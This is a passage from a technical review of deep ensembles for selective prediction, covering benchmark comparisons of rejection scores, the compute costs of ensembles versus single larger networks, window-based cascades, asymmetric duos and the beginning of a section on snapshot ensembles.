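| More than two classes | 70% | 0.117 | 0.127 | 0.256 |

With two classes, an ensemble of ten networks did no better than a single network. With more classes, the ensemble's relative error was about 8% lower at both coverages. At 99% coverage a system answers almost everything, so nearly all of that difference comes from accuracy. If the ensemble had also ranked its errors much better, its proportional lead should have grown as coverage fell, but it hardly changed. This suggests that most of the gain came from making fewer mistakes, though it is a rough inference from averages over many datasets.

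The result may understate what averaged confidence can do. Averaging improves the ranking by lowering confidence on inputs where the members disagree, but ENS+SR, as the formula defines it, leaves inputs near the top when members confidently disagree on them. Ding, Cao and Luo proved their theorem for averaged confidence.

ENS+SR had the best average rank at every coverage for both kinds of task, but in each comparison 8 to 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. No version of self-adaptive training was ever significantly worse than the best, consistent with its close second place in Rabanser and Papernot's test. ENS was significantly worse at least once, although it uses the same kind of ten-network ensemble as ENS+SR.

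ENS was worse than ENS+SR at finding errors on familiar data, but it did better when Pugnana and colleagues replaced the test images with random pixels, all of which a classifier should reject. Averaged over the target coverages and the 20 image datasets, ENS accepted 22% of these images and ENS+SR accepted 35%, the two lowest rates among the 16 methods that can handle more than two classes.

A user may also set a target error rate and ask for as much coverage as possible. Pugnana and colleagues tested this with Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold search. When the target was a tenth of the error rate from guessing the most common class, ENS+SR answered 48% of inputs. Only SCROSS answered more, at 56%. SCROSS uses a single network's confidence but sets the threshold by cross-validation, so it can train on the data that other methods reserve for setting the threshold. ENS+SR's actual error rate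 was about a third of the target, the lowest ratio of any method.

Ensembles did not solve uneven rejection. On seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples, all methods except PLUGINAUC and AUCROSS increasingly rejected that class as coverage fell. Those two are designed to raise the classifier's AUROC for telling the two classes apart. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods had cut the rarer class to less than half its normal share among the accepted inputs. If the rarer class is patients with a disease, a system can have a low selective risk because it mostly answers for healthy patients.

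Pugnana and colleagues trained each method once per dataset and resampled only the test data, so they did not measure how much a method's performance varies between training runs. This matters when the difference between one network and an ensemble is small, because a single network's performance depends on its random starting weights.

### Ten networks on ImageNet

A newer comparison gave a clearer result on the same question. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a software library for uncertainty methods and use it to test 23 of them on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The deep ensemble has ten members and ranks its predictions by the entropy of the members' average prediction. They score each method by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, averaged over three runs. Since the curve covers every rejection rate, one minus this area is the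 AURC.

The table shows a selection of the ImageNet results and the corresponding ones on CIFAR-10, for which the basic network was the smaller ResNet-18.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 0.934 | 0.988 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.997 |
| Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.982 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.995 |
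| One network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.994 |
| Evidential learning | 0.907 | 0.987 |

Credal methods represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one. Deep deterministic uncertainty trains a single network so that distances between its internal features roughly reflect distances between inputs. Evidential learning trains a single network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities.

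On ImageNet, the ensemble did best, but only six of the 23 methods beat an ordinary single network. Four of those six, including the ensemble, combine ten trained networks. The differences look tiny on this scale because most of the area is accuracy that any reasonable classifier would reach. Expressed as AURC, the ensemble's result is 0.065, about 11% lower than the single network's 0.073. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble cut AURC by more than half, from about 0.007 to 0.003. Both reductions reflect fewer errors as well as better ranking.

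The members' starting weights probably explain part of the contrast between the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, each network started from its own random weights. On ImageNet, all ten started from the same published, pretrained weights and trained for another 20 epochs, so they could differ only through the randomness of training. Fort and colleagues found that starting weights make members differ more than the order of the data does. The ImageNet result may therefore understate what ten fully independent networks could do, but it is realistic for users who adapt a published model. The five-member ensemble in the thyroid study had the same limitation and a similarly small gain.

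The credal wrapper reuses the deep ensemble's ten networks without further training, so comparing the two shows the effect of the choice of score unusually clearly. The wrapper records the lowest and highest probability that any network assigns to each class, and its uncertainty score is the largest entropy of any distribution within these bounds. Its rule for choosing answers also differs slightly from plain averaging. On ImageNet, these changes reduced the gain over a single network from 0.008 to 0.003, but the wrapper was better than the ensemble at detecting images from outside ImageNet.

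Hofman and colleagues also scored the ensemble's ImageNet predictions in three ways. The AURC was 0.0649 with the total uncertainty that matches the Brier score, 0.0655 with the entropy of the average, and 0.0676 with averaged confidence. Averaged confidence did worst even though theory recommends it for right-or-wrong answers. The theory assumes that the ensemble's probabilities rank inputs by their true error rates. With a thousand classes, the probabilities of the runner-up classes evidently contain some information about errors that is not in the largest probability. The differences were far larger than the variation between runs, and the gap between best and worst was about a third of the ensemble's advantage over one network. On CIFAR-10, all three scores gave 0.0030.

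They recommend using the best method for the task at hand, or a deep ensemble if one method has to serve several purposes. Ensembles were consistently among the best methods for selective prediction, detection of unfamiliar images and active learning, in which a model chooses the examples whose labels would help it most. There were exceptions, notably an active-learning task with tabular data on which a single network did better. Where ten networks require too much computation, they suggest deep deterministic uncertainty, which improved slightly on the ordinary network in both columns of the table.

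### Data that differ from the training set

Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019). The study trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly corrupted versions of it, for example with added blur or noise. Deep ensembles performed best on most measures, including accuracy and calibration. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean data, lost much of its benefit as the corruption increased. An ensemble of about five members gave most of the improvement.

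These results are weaker evidence about rejection than they may appear. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that such studies usually rely on cross-entropy and the Brier score, which measure calibration and ranking together. Consider a two-class task on which corruption has lowered accuracy to 60%. One network has a confidence of 0.99 when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong, so it ranks its answers perfectly. An ensemble with the same answers has a confidence of 0.65 every time, so its confidence is useless for rejection. The ensemble still has a much better Brier score, 0.485 against 0.722, because the single network is so overconfident.

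A test built around referral avoids this problem. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021) used photographs of the retina to simulate a clinic in which a model diagnoses some patients and refers the uncertain ones to a doctor. They compared how well deep ensembles, single networks and several Bayesian methods performed on the remaining patients as the share referred rose. In one task, the training images came from the United States and the test images from India. In another, the training data left out the most severe cases. A real screening service could face either shift, and the referral curve measures the outcome the service cares about.

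Jaeger and colleagues took the same view and tested rejection scores on a range of shifts, including corrupted images, tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals and subtypes of known classes that were missing from training. They did not test deep ensembles. The closest method in their study is Monte Carlo dropout, with 50 passes through one network. Their study still helps with the question of whether disagreement between ensemble members might rank errors as well as averaged confidence does under shift. Disagreement ranks them less well on familiar data, but a model's lack of knowledge should matter more under shift.

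That did not happen with dropout. The table shows AURC for their convolutional networks, with the same 50 passes scored in two ways.

| Test data | Averaged confidence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.0814 | 0.0882 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.269 | 0.282 |
| CIFAR-100, missing subtypes | 0.217 | 0.221 |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 0.151 | 0.164 |
| Wildlife cameras, shifted | 0.0659 | 0.0710 |
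| BREEDS objects, missing subtypes | 0.173 | 0.176 |

Averaged confidence was a better rejection score than mutual information on all six shifts where the correct class was still among the available answers. The test used dropout passes, which vary less than separately trained networks, so the result might not fully carry over to deep ensembles. Still, it shows that a change in the data doesn't by itself make mutual information the better score.

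### When the answer is an outline

In medical segmentation, disagreement between ensemble members does much better. A segmentation network marks which voxels, the small cubes that make up a 3D scan, belong to an organ or tumor. Its answer can be anywhere between perfect and useless. The usual measure is the Dice score, which for two outlines $A$ and $B$ is

$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

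It equals 1 when the outlines coincide and 0 when they do not overlap.

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, compared ways to decide whether to accept a whole segmentation or send it for correction. They used five public collections of 3D scans, with test data that differed from the training data in realistic ways. Some of the methods combine voxel-level uncertainties into one number, and others score the whole image directly. The most reliable score was the average Dice between every pair of ensemble members,

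$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{Dice}(A_i,A_j)$$

where $A_i$ is the outline from member $i$. A low value means that the members draw different outlines, so this is a pure measure of disagreement.

The success of the Dice between members fits the principle that a rejection score should estimate the loss by which the user judges the answer. If each member's outline is a plausible version of the truth, the Dice between members estimates how well such an outline would match the true one. Mutual information is not linked in this way to whether a classification is right, since members can all give the same uncertain prediction. In segmentation, uncertainty about where a tumor ends is more likely to produce different outlines.

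Pairwise Dice also avoids penalizing large objects, as averaging uncertainty over a scan tends to do. Suppose two members outline a large tumor as 10,000 and 10,200 voxels, with the first outline entirely inside the second. They disagree on 200 voxels, but their Dice is 0.99. In another scan, one member marks a small tumor of 150 voxels and the other finds nothing. They disagree on only 150 voxels, but their Dice is 0. A score that counts disputed voxels would reject the first scan before the second, even though the second patient may have a tumor that the system would miss.

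Because segmentations can be slightly or badly wrong, Zenk and colleagues recommend risk-coverage curves with a continuous risk, such as one minus the Dice score. In their example, four scans with risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72 are ranked perfectly. Swapping the first two has the same effect on a rank correlation as swapping the last two, although the first mistake is far more serious. The area under the risk-coverage curve rises from 0.335 for the perfect order to 0.435 after the first swap, but only to 0.336 after the second.

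They also argue that comparisons should keep the segmentation model fixed where possible. Some rejection methods require changes to the network, such as extra dropout layers, which can worsen the segmentations.

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, tested how much a small ensemble adds to an already strong network. Using MRI scans of brain tumors from an international challenge, they trained three copies of nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system, with different random seeds. They compared the average of the three with a single nnU-Net on 271 scans that none of the networks had seen in training. Unlike Zenk and colleagues, they measured error detection voxel by voxel, in the region around the tumor. The ensemble and the single network both used confidence as the score. The table gives the ensemble's result minus the single network's.

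| Measure | Whole tumor | Tumor core | Enhancing tumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | +0.003 | +0.004 | +0.007 |
| AUROC for voxel errors | +0.004 | +0.009 | +0.007 |
| AURC | −0.002 | −0.004 | −0.003 |
| Calibration error | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.010 |

All twelve differences favor the ensemble and are statistically significant, but they are small. The single network's AURC was around 0.03 to 0.04, so the ensemble reduced it by roughly 5 to 13%. AUROC rose along with Dice, so the ranking itself probably improved a little, although the two systems' AUROCs are not strictly comparable because the systems make different errors. On a measure of the largest boundary errors, averaging improved the outlines of enhancing tumor but worsened those of the tumor core.

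Shet and colleagues then degraded the scans in controlled ways. Under the strongest distortion of brightness across the image, the single network's Dice fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its calibration error rose by about a quarter, but its average uncertainty rose by only 5%. The variance between the ensemble's three members rose by 23% under the same distortion and by 31% under the strongest blur. They conclude that, for a whole scan, disagreement between members is more sensitive to this kind of shift than the single network's average uncertainty.

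The rise in disagreement under blur does not show that disagreement can identify bad segmentations. The percentages are averages over all 271 scans. If disagreement commonly differs by a factor of two between ordinary scans, a 31% rise would leave most blurred scans well within the normal range. The segmentations also remained good, so using a score that rose sharply with blur could lead to rejecting many useful ones. A direct test would check whether the individual scans with the lowest Dice had the highest disagreement. Voxel-level error detection was slightly worse on the degraded scans, with AUROC falling from about 0.87 to 0.86.

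On the challenge's official validation scans, the ensemble of five networks that Shet and colleagues submitted showed a different weakness. It typically failed by missing small tumors separate from the main one. If all five networks confidently miss the same tumor, neither their disagreement nor their averaged confidence can reveal it. The researchers could not check how often this happened from the challenge's results.

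### Why the verdicts conflict

The results conflict partly because the comparisons depend on which single network is used. Galil and colleagues tested 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and found that networks differ greatly in how well their own confidence ranks errors. One vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, could reach 99% accuracy while answering 47% of the images. No other type of network could answer more than 30% at that accuracy. Networks trained by distillation, or learning to imitate another network's outputs, also tended to rank their errors better than the same design trained normally. An ensemble of ordinary ResNets may therefore easily beat one of its own members and still lose to a better single network. Galil and colleagues studied single networks and Monte Carlo dropout, so their results do not measure what averaging several of the best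 networks would add. The ensemble comparisons in Pugnana's benchmark, probly and the brain tumor study also do not give the single network as much computation as the whole ensemble.

Rounding can also make a single network look much worse than it is. When a classifier is extremely confident, a computer may round its largest probability to exactly 1, so many inputs tie for the top score and can no longer be ranked against each other. Jaeger and colleagues found that a vision transformer's AURC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.0035 with the usual 32-bit numbers to 0.00095 with 64-bit numbers, although the network and its answers were the same. For their convolutional network the difference was negligible. Averaging should make an ensemble less vulnerable to this problem, since its confidence is exactly 1 only if every member's is. In a test that ignores rounding, an ensemble could therefore show an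 improvement that a single network would also get from a more precise number format.

Temperature scaling can distort the baseline in a similar way. In probly's ImageNet test, it lowered the area under the accuracy-rejection curve from 0.927 to 0.914, a loss larger than the gain from using ten networks. Scaling leaves the answers unchanged, so the loss comes from the ranking. Galil and colleagues measured AUROC gains from temperature scaling, but networks tended to lose AUROC when the procedure chose a temperature above 1. Comparing an ensemble with a temperature-scaled network can therefore give a very different result from comparing it with the unscaled network.

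The rejection score can reverse a verdict even when the predictions stay the same. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues obtained these AURCs from ordinary confidence and from the 50 dropout passes:

| Method | Score | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | Single-model confidence | 0.0702 |
| 50 dropout passes | Averaged confidence | 0.0670 |
| 50 dropout passes | Entropy of the average | 0.0724 |
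| 50 dropout passes | Mutual information | 0.0769 |

Dropout is better than a single pass with the first of its three scores and worse with the other two. This may help to explain why Galil and colleagues, who used entropy, found that dropout consistently made selective prediction worse, while Jaeger and colleagues, who used averaged confidence with a convolutional network, found that it helped on all six familiar test sets. The two studies also used different networks. The choice of score also changes the ranking in probly's ImageNet results, where Monte Carlo dropout has a lower AURC than the Laplace approximation (a method that estimates the uncertainty of a trained network's weights) with entropy, but a higher AURC with averaged confidence.

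AUROC and AURC can favor different methods when a method changes the classifier's answers, as ensembles do. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability that a classifier assigns to the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a better AUROC for error detection than Monte Carlo dropout with averaged confidence. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, which left fewer undetected errors and gave it a lower AURC on both datasets (0.0670 compared with 0.0727 on CIFAR-100).

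The improvements that ensembles usually make are hard to detect on small test sets. Suppose one network makes 100 errors on the inputs it accepts and an ensemble makes 92, which is 8% fewer. If they share 60 of the errors, 40 belong to the network alone and 32 to the ensemble alone. Chance alone would typically make the difference between these two counts vary by about $\sqrt{40+32}\approx 8.5$, which is more than the improvement of 8 errors. Testing on dozens of datasets can reveal a pattern that no single dataset could establish, but the result then depends on the statistical method. Pugnana and colleagues compared the average ranks of up to 18 methods and had to allow for 153 possible pairs, whereas Shet and colleagues compared two systems on the same 271 scans. An AUROC gain of 0.004 could therefore be significant in the brain tumor study while an 8% lower relative error did not separate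 the ensemble from its closest competing methods on the 44 datasets.

Finally, the amount of shift changes how much the summary measures depend on accuracy and on ranking. In the AUGRC formula given earlier, the term for misplaced pairs makes up 79% of the total at 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90, but only 38% if a shift lowers accuracy to 60% and AUROC to 0.80. Raising accuracy by five points then improves the AUGRC by 0.021, while raising AUROC by the same amount improves it by 0.012. An ensemble that loses less accuracy than other methods on corrupted data can therefore score much better even if its ranking is no better. When the inputs belong to none of the known classes, every answer is wrong, so there are no correct answers to rank above the errors. Success then depends on recognizing unfamiliar inputs, which is how ENS could beat ENS+SR on random pixels after losing to it on ordinary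 data.

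## What several networks cost, and how to run fewer of them

Most of the comparisons so far are between an ensemble and one of its own members, which needs only a fraction of the computation. A user with a fixed budget could instead use the same resources for one larger network. Whether an ensemble is worthwhile depends on which resources matter to that user and how many members have to run for each input.

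### Four costs

An ensemble of $M$ networks of equal size requires more resources than one network. Running the members in parallel reduces the delay but does not reduce the total computation.

| Cost | One after another | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Training arithmetic | $M$ times | $M$ times, but finished sooner |
| Storage | $M$ times | $M$ times, spread over the machines |
| Arithmetic per prediction | $M$ times | $M$ times |
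| Waiting time per prediction | About $M$ times | About the same as one network |

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), a work on small devices, repeats the common complaint that the computation needed for training grows linearly with the number of networks. The members train independently, however, so five machines can train five members in the time one machine takes to train one. Storage matters most on phones and on accelerators that a single network nearly fills. A network with 100 million weights at four bytes each takes up 400 megabytes, and five such networks take up two gigabytes. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training and storage by reusing one trained network, but it still has to run that network several times, as *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) notes.

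Researchers usually measure the arithmetic in a prediction by counting multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) reports that one ResNet-50 network needs 4.09 billion MACs per ImageNet image and two need 8.18 billion. On an ordinary processor, one network took 39.7 milliseconds per image and two in sequence took 84.2. Adding a second processor could reduce the wait to about 40 milliseconds, but the two processors would still do twice the work. With fixed hardware and a steady stream of images, this extra work reduces throughput. On one graphics processor, throughput fell from 826 images per second to 439.

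### The case for one larger network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a single larger network can provide everything an ensemble does. They built ensembles of four or five copies of a network and compared them with single networks that other researchers had trained. The comparison covered ensembles of ten architectures and 137 single networks on CIFAR-10, and ensembles of three architectures and 78 single networks on ImageNet. They tested on the ordinary test images and on shifted ones from the same classes, including newly collected test sets and artificially corrupted images.

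They first tested whether disagreement between members signals shifted data in a way that no single network could. Disagreement did rise on shifted data, but so did each member's own uncertainty. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for ordinary and shifted data. The difference was usually a few percent at most, or not statistically significant. Some corruptions produced larger gaps, but not consistently across architectures.

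In the most direct comparison, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider version of the same design. Their accuracies were practically equal, at 94.26% and 94.28% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% and 86.26% on a newly collected test set. Abe and colleagues also calculated how much each system improved on a single ResNet-18's Brier score for each image. The two systems' improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 images and 0.76 on the new ones, so the ensemble and the wide network mostly helped on the same images.

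The paper's last argument concerns robustness. A network's accuracy on shifted data usually tracks its accuracy on ordinary data so closely that a plot of many networks is nearly a straight line. Ensembles did no better than this line predicts, which suggests that they have no special resistance to shift. This held for error rate, cross-entropy, the Brier score and a squared form of calibration error, and for ensembles that mixed different architectures. The one partial exception was on the newly collected CIFAR-10 images, where ensembles did somewhat better than expected on ordinary calibration error.

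Abe and colleagues report neither AURC nor AUROC for error detection, so they did not directly measure how well either kind of system ranks its errors. The Brier score and cross-entropy mix ranking with calibration. The correlation of 0.81 makes similar rankings plausible, but it leaves about a third of the variation in the improvements unexplained. In the one direct comparison described earlier, however, Ding, Cao and Luo found a much lower AURC for four averaged networks than for a single larger one of similar accuracy. They tested one architecture on one dataset, so whether the two kinds of system rank errors equally well is still fairly open.

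The comparison also matches accuracy but not computation. Dern and colleagues describe the WideResNet as four times as wide as a ResNet-18. A convolutional layer's arithmetic grows with the product of its input and output channels, so making every layer four times as wide requires roughly 16 times the arithmetic. Four copies of the narrow network need only four times as much. By this estimate, the single network that made the ensemble unnecessary needed about four times as much arithmetic as the ensemble. Abe and colleagues accept that a limit on parameters or arithmetic may decide the choice in practice, and that finding a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

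Dern and colleagues proved that in random-feature regression, an ensemble whose members can all fit the training data exactly makes nearly the same predictions as one larger model with the same total number of parameters. This supports the objection that one larger model could do as well as an ensemble, but only for a simplified kind of regression model. The proof does not cover classifiers that learn their own features, so experiments are needed to find out which option performs better for the same amount of computation.

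### What the same computation buys

Whether an ensemble is more accurate than one larger network that needs the same number of operations depends on the size of the networks. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (2020) compared networks from the EfficientNet family, which runs from the small B0 to the very large B7. Ensembles of the small networks struggled to beat the equivalent single network. From B3 upwards the ensembles did better, and two B3 networks were more accurate than one B4 while needing fewer operations.

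Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in *Wisdom of Committees* and also reported the compute used for training, measured in days on Google's TPU chips.

| System | ImageNet accuracy | Billion operations per image | Training (TPU days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B6 | 83.7% | 19.1 | 128 |
| One B3 and two B4 | 83.6% | 10.6 | 88 |
| One B7 | 84.1% | 37.0 | 160 |
| Two B5 | 84.1% | 20.5 | 96 |
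| Three B5 | 84.3% | 30.8 | 144 |

Two B5 networks matched the accuracy of one B7 with 45% less arithmetic per image and 40% less training. An ensemble can therefore reach a given accuracy with less computation than a single larger network. Among MobileNetV2 networks, which are small enough for phones, ensembles needed more operations than single networks of similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that large networks err mainly because of variation between training runs, which averaging reduces, while small networks err mainly because they are too simple for the task. Copies of a network that is too simple tend to make the same mistakes.

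Xia and Bouganis tested whether this pattern also holds for rejection. They trained pairs of networks on ImageNet at five sizes of EfficientNet (B0 to B4) and five of MobileNetV2, and compared each pair with the larger single networks in its family. They measured coverage at 5% selective risk and selective risk at 80% coverage. The pairs did slightly worse than single networks using the same compute at the low end of the compute range, and better at the high end. They trained only two networks of each size, so the point where pairs become better could shift with other training runs. They also compared the pairs only with larger versions of the same design, and a better design could outperform both.

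The pairs had a clearer advantage with unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis mixed ImageNet photographs with images from two collections whose subjects fall outside the ImageNet classes. They set the threshold to keep 80% or 95% of the familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones got through. Making a single network larger helped inconsistently, and with EfficientNet and photographs of plants it sometimes didn't help at all. Adding a second network consistently reduced the number of unfamiliar images that got through.

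Xia and Bouganis found that pairs of EfficientNets used computation more efficiently than larger single ones when the task was to reject both misclassified images and images from unfamiliar classes. This result weakens the general claim that a larger network is an adequate replacement for an ensemble. It does not contradict the results of Abe and colleagues, whose shifted images still belonged to the known classes.

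### Rechecking only the borderline inputs

One network is often enough to decide whether to accept or reject an input. If its confidence is far above or below the threshold, adding a second network probably won't change the decision. Xia and Bouganis therefore run the second network only on inputs near the threshold. A system that runs networks in sequence and stops early on some inputs is called a cascade.

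Their version works as follows:

1. Train two networks separately, as for any deep ensemble.
2. Run the first network on held-out labelled data, and find the confidence threshold that meets the user's target, such as 5% selective risk.
3. Mark a window around that threshold containing the 10% of inputs ranked just above it and the 10% just below.
4. For a new input, run the first network. If its confidence falls outside the window, keep its answer and its confidence.
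5. If its confidence falls inside the window, run the second network as well, and use the averaged probabilities for both the answer and the confidence.
6. Accept or reject by a final threshold, which comes from running the whole cascade on the held-out data.

The final threshold must be calculated separately because some inputs are scored by one network's confidence and others by the average confidence of two. These scores must be on comparable scales, and Xia and Bouganis warn that the method would probably fail if each stage used a different type of score.

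Suppose the window runs from 0.70 to 0.88 and the final threshold is 0.79. After running one network, the system accepts an input with a confidence of 0.97 and rejects one with 0.35. An input with 0.76 goes to the second network, which gives the same class 0.92. The average is 0.84, so the system accepts an answer it would have rejected using the first network alone. Another input gets 0.85 from the first network, but the second gives that class only 0.41. No other class has a higher average, so the confidence is 0.63 and the system rejects the answer.

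Xia and Bouganis use averaged confidence for the pair because it rejected errors better than the mean of the two networks' own confidences. The ENS+SR formula in Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark uses that mean, so this result is further evidence against the formula.

### Why the usual rule wastes work

Cascades are an old way to save computation, and they usually follow a simpler rule. The system stops if the first network's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise it runs the next network. Wang and colleagues tested cascades that had to answer every input. One of them, a B3 followed by up to three B5 networks, matched the accuracy of a single B7 with an average of 6.9 billion operations per image instead of 37 billion. The B3 alone handled 67.3% of the images, and only 5.5% needed all four networks.

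Under selective prediction, this rule mostly rechecks inputs that the system is unlikely to answer even afterward. Suppose a system ranks 1,000 inputs by the first network's confidence and answers the top 540. If it can recheck only 200, the rule sends the inputs ranked 801 to 1,000 to the second network. The second network may correct many of those answers, which would raise accuracy at full coverage. But an input ranked 801 would have to move up about 260 places before the system accepted it, so most of the corrected answers never reach the user.

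The window covers places 441 to 640 instead, where a moderate change in confidence can reverse the decision. To recheck these borderline inputs under the usual rule, the system would also have to send everything ranked below them to the second network. That network would then run on 560 inputs instead of 200, raising the average from 1.2 to 1.56 networks per input.

Xia and Bouganis saw this effect with a pair of EfficientNet-B2 networks. Under the usual rule, accuracy over all inputs rose quickly as they allowed more computation, but coverage at 5% risk barely rose until the cascade was passing inputs near the acceptance threshold to the second network. With the window, coverage rose almost immediately. Accuracy over all inputs improved less than under the usual rule, but this does no harm when the system rejects the inputs that account for the difference.

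### What the cascade saves

If the cascade sends a share $q$ of the inputs to the second network, and both networks are the same size, the average compute per input is $1+q$ times that of one network, or 1.2 times when $q$ is 20%. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using networks that other researchers trained.

| System | Coverage at 5% risk | Risk at 80% coverage | Billion MACs per image | Images per second (GPU) | Milliseconds per image (CPU) |
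|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 12.9% | 4.09 | 826 | 39.7 |
| Two networks | 57.5% | 11.7% | 8.18 | 439 | 84.2 |
| Window cascade | 57.0% | 11.9% | 4.91 | 687 | 50.6 |

At 5% risk, adding a second network lets the system answer 33 more images per thousand. The cascade keeps 28 of those 33 with a fifth of the added arithmetic. It saves slightly less time than arithmetic, since it needs 20% more arithmetic than one network but its average wait is 27% longer.

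Pairs of small networks had been slightly less computationally efficient than one larger network, but running them as cascades made them more efficient at every size tested, in both families. A cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks had about the same coverage at 5% risk as a single B4, with less than 30% of the MACs. The window also worked on single networks built to produce intermediate answers before their last layer, so the method doesn't require an ensemble.

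Inside the window, the second network can correct an answer as well as move it across the threshold, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better ranking.

*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) describes a related scheme for language models, which sends each question to a small model first. If the small model's confidence is high the system answers, if it is very low the system abstains, and only questions in between go to a larger model. Compared with cascades in which only the last model may abstain, early abstention lowered costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. These are averages over six benchmarks that range from school mathematics to summarization. An overall score that adds up errors, cost and abstentions improved by 2.2% on average, with results on individual benchmarks ranging from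 2% worse to 7.3% better. This is not a deep ensemble, because the models differ in size and the system never averages their outputs. It works because large models often fail on the same questions as small ones, whereas an ensemble gains most when its members fail on different inputs.

### Limits of the cascade

Each window position suits one target. Near that target, the cascade's risk-coverage curve is close to the full pair's, and further away it returns to the first network's. AURC averages over every coverage, so it is unsuitable for a cascade with a fixed window. A clinic that changed its target from 5% risk to 2% would have to move the window but would not have to retrain either network.

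The cascade also never runs the second network on the first network's most confident errors. Suppose the first network gives a wrong class 0.97 and the second would have given it 0.41. The average is 0.69, so the full pair rejects the answer, but the cascade accepts it without running the second network. Averaging normally catches this kind of error. ResNet-50 lost only half a percentage point of coverage, but the loss could be larger where confident errors are common.

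Shifted data can slow the cascade down, because more inputs may fall inside a window set using familiar ones. Xia and Bouganis tested this with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar ones. About 15% of the familiar images should have fallen inside the window, since only 5% rank below the threshold. About half of the mixture did, which implies that roughly 85% of the unfamiliar images went to the second network. Each image therefore used about 1.5 networks on average, instead of 1.15. Redrawing the window from the scores of incoming images removed most of the extra computation and needed no labels, but checking the error rate on new data still requires them.

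Reducing the average amount of computation is also little help to a system with a strict deadline, because inputs inside the window have to go through both networks in turn. Starting the two together would remove this delay, but every input would then use both networks. One of Wang and colleagues' cascades matched a single B6 with an average of 4.1 billion operations, but its worst case was 25.9 billion, more than the B6's 19.1 billion. By restricting their choice of networks, they cut the worst case to 15.0 billion while the average rose only to 4.2 billion.

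A cascade doesn't reduce training or storage, since both networks must be trained and stored before it can skip one. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running a single trained network on the image at its normal size and then, if confidence is low, on a larger version. A B6 used this way matched a B7's accuracy with an average of 22.8 billion operations instead of 37 billion. They tested only accuracy, and two passes through the same weights probably share more errors than two separate networks do.

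### A smaller second network

The second network can also be much smaller than the first, which lowers all four costs. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, pair a large image classifier with a small "sidekick" and combine their raw outputs, before the softmax, as a weighted sum:

$$f_{\text{duo}}(x)=T_{\text{large}}\,f_{\text{large}}(x)+T_{\text{small}}\,f_{\text{small}}(x)$$

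The weights on the two networks' outputs are chosen by minimizing cross-entropy on held-out data. If the small network doesn't help, its weight can fall to zero. One possible pair combines a large network (89 million parameters, 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet) with a small one (9 million parameters, 79.7%). The small network adds about 11% to the arithmetic and 10% to the storage, while a second copy of the large one would double both. Equal weights, as in an ordinary deep ensemble, often made such pairs less accurate than the large network alone.

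Across five image test sets, duos almost always had a better AUROC for error detection than the large network alone, even when the sidekick was very small. They also had a lower AURC and could answer more images at 98% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then separated ranking from accuracy by keeping the large network's answers and taking only the confidence from the duo. Most of the improvement remained, so a much weaker network can help identify a stronger network's errors even when it corrects none of them.

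This is more direct evidence about ranking than Abe and colleagues or Xia and Bouganis provide. However, Zhou and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the single networks in their baseline, which may have weakened it, since temperature scaling made ranking worse in probly's ImageNet test. They also tested only image classification. The method still suits users who adapt a large published model, because a sidekick with a different design and its own pretraining is likely to make different errors, unlike a second copy that starts from the same pretrained weights.

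## Snapshot ensembles: several members from one training run

Snapshot ensembles save several copies of one network while it trains and average their predictions. This reduces the computation needed for training, whereas cascades and small second networks reduce the computation needed for each prediction.

### A learning rate that falls and restarts

Copies saved during an ordinary training run make poor members, because the early ones have not learned enough and the late ones are nearly identical. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, got better copies by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step:

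1. Start with a high learning rate $\alpha_0$ and lower it almost to zero, so that the network settles into a region of low loss.
2. Save a copy of the weights.
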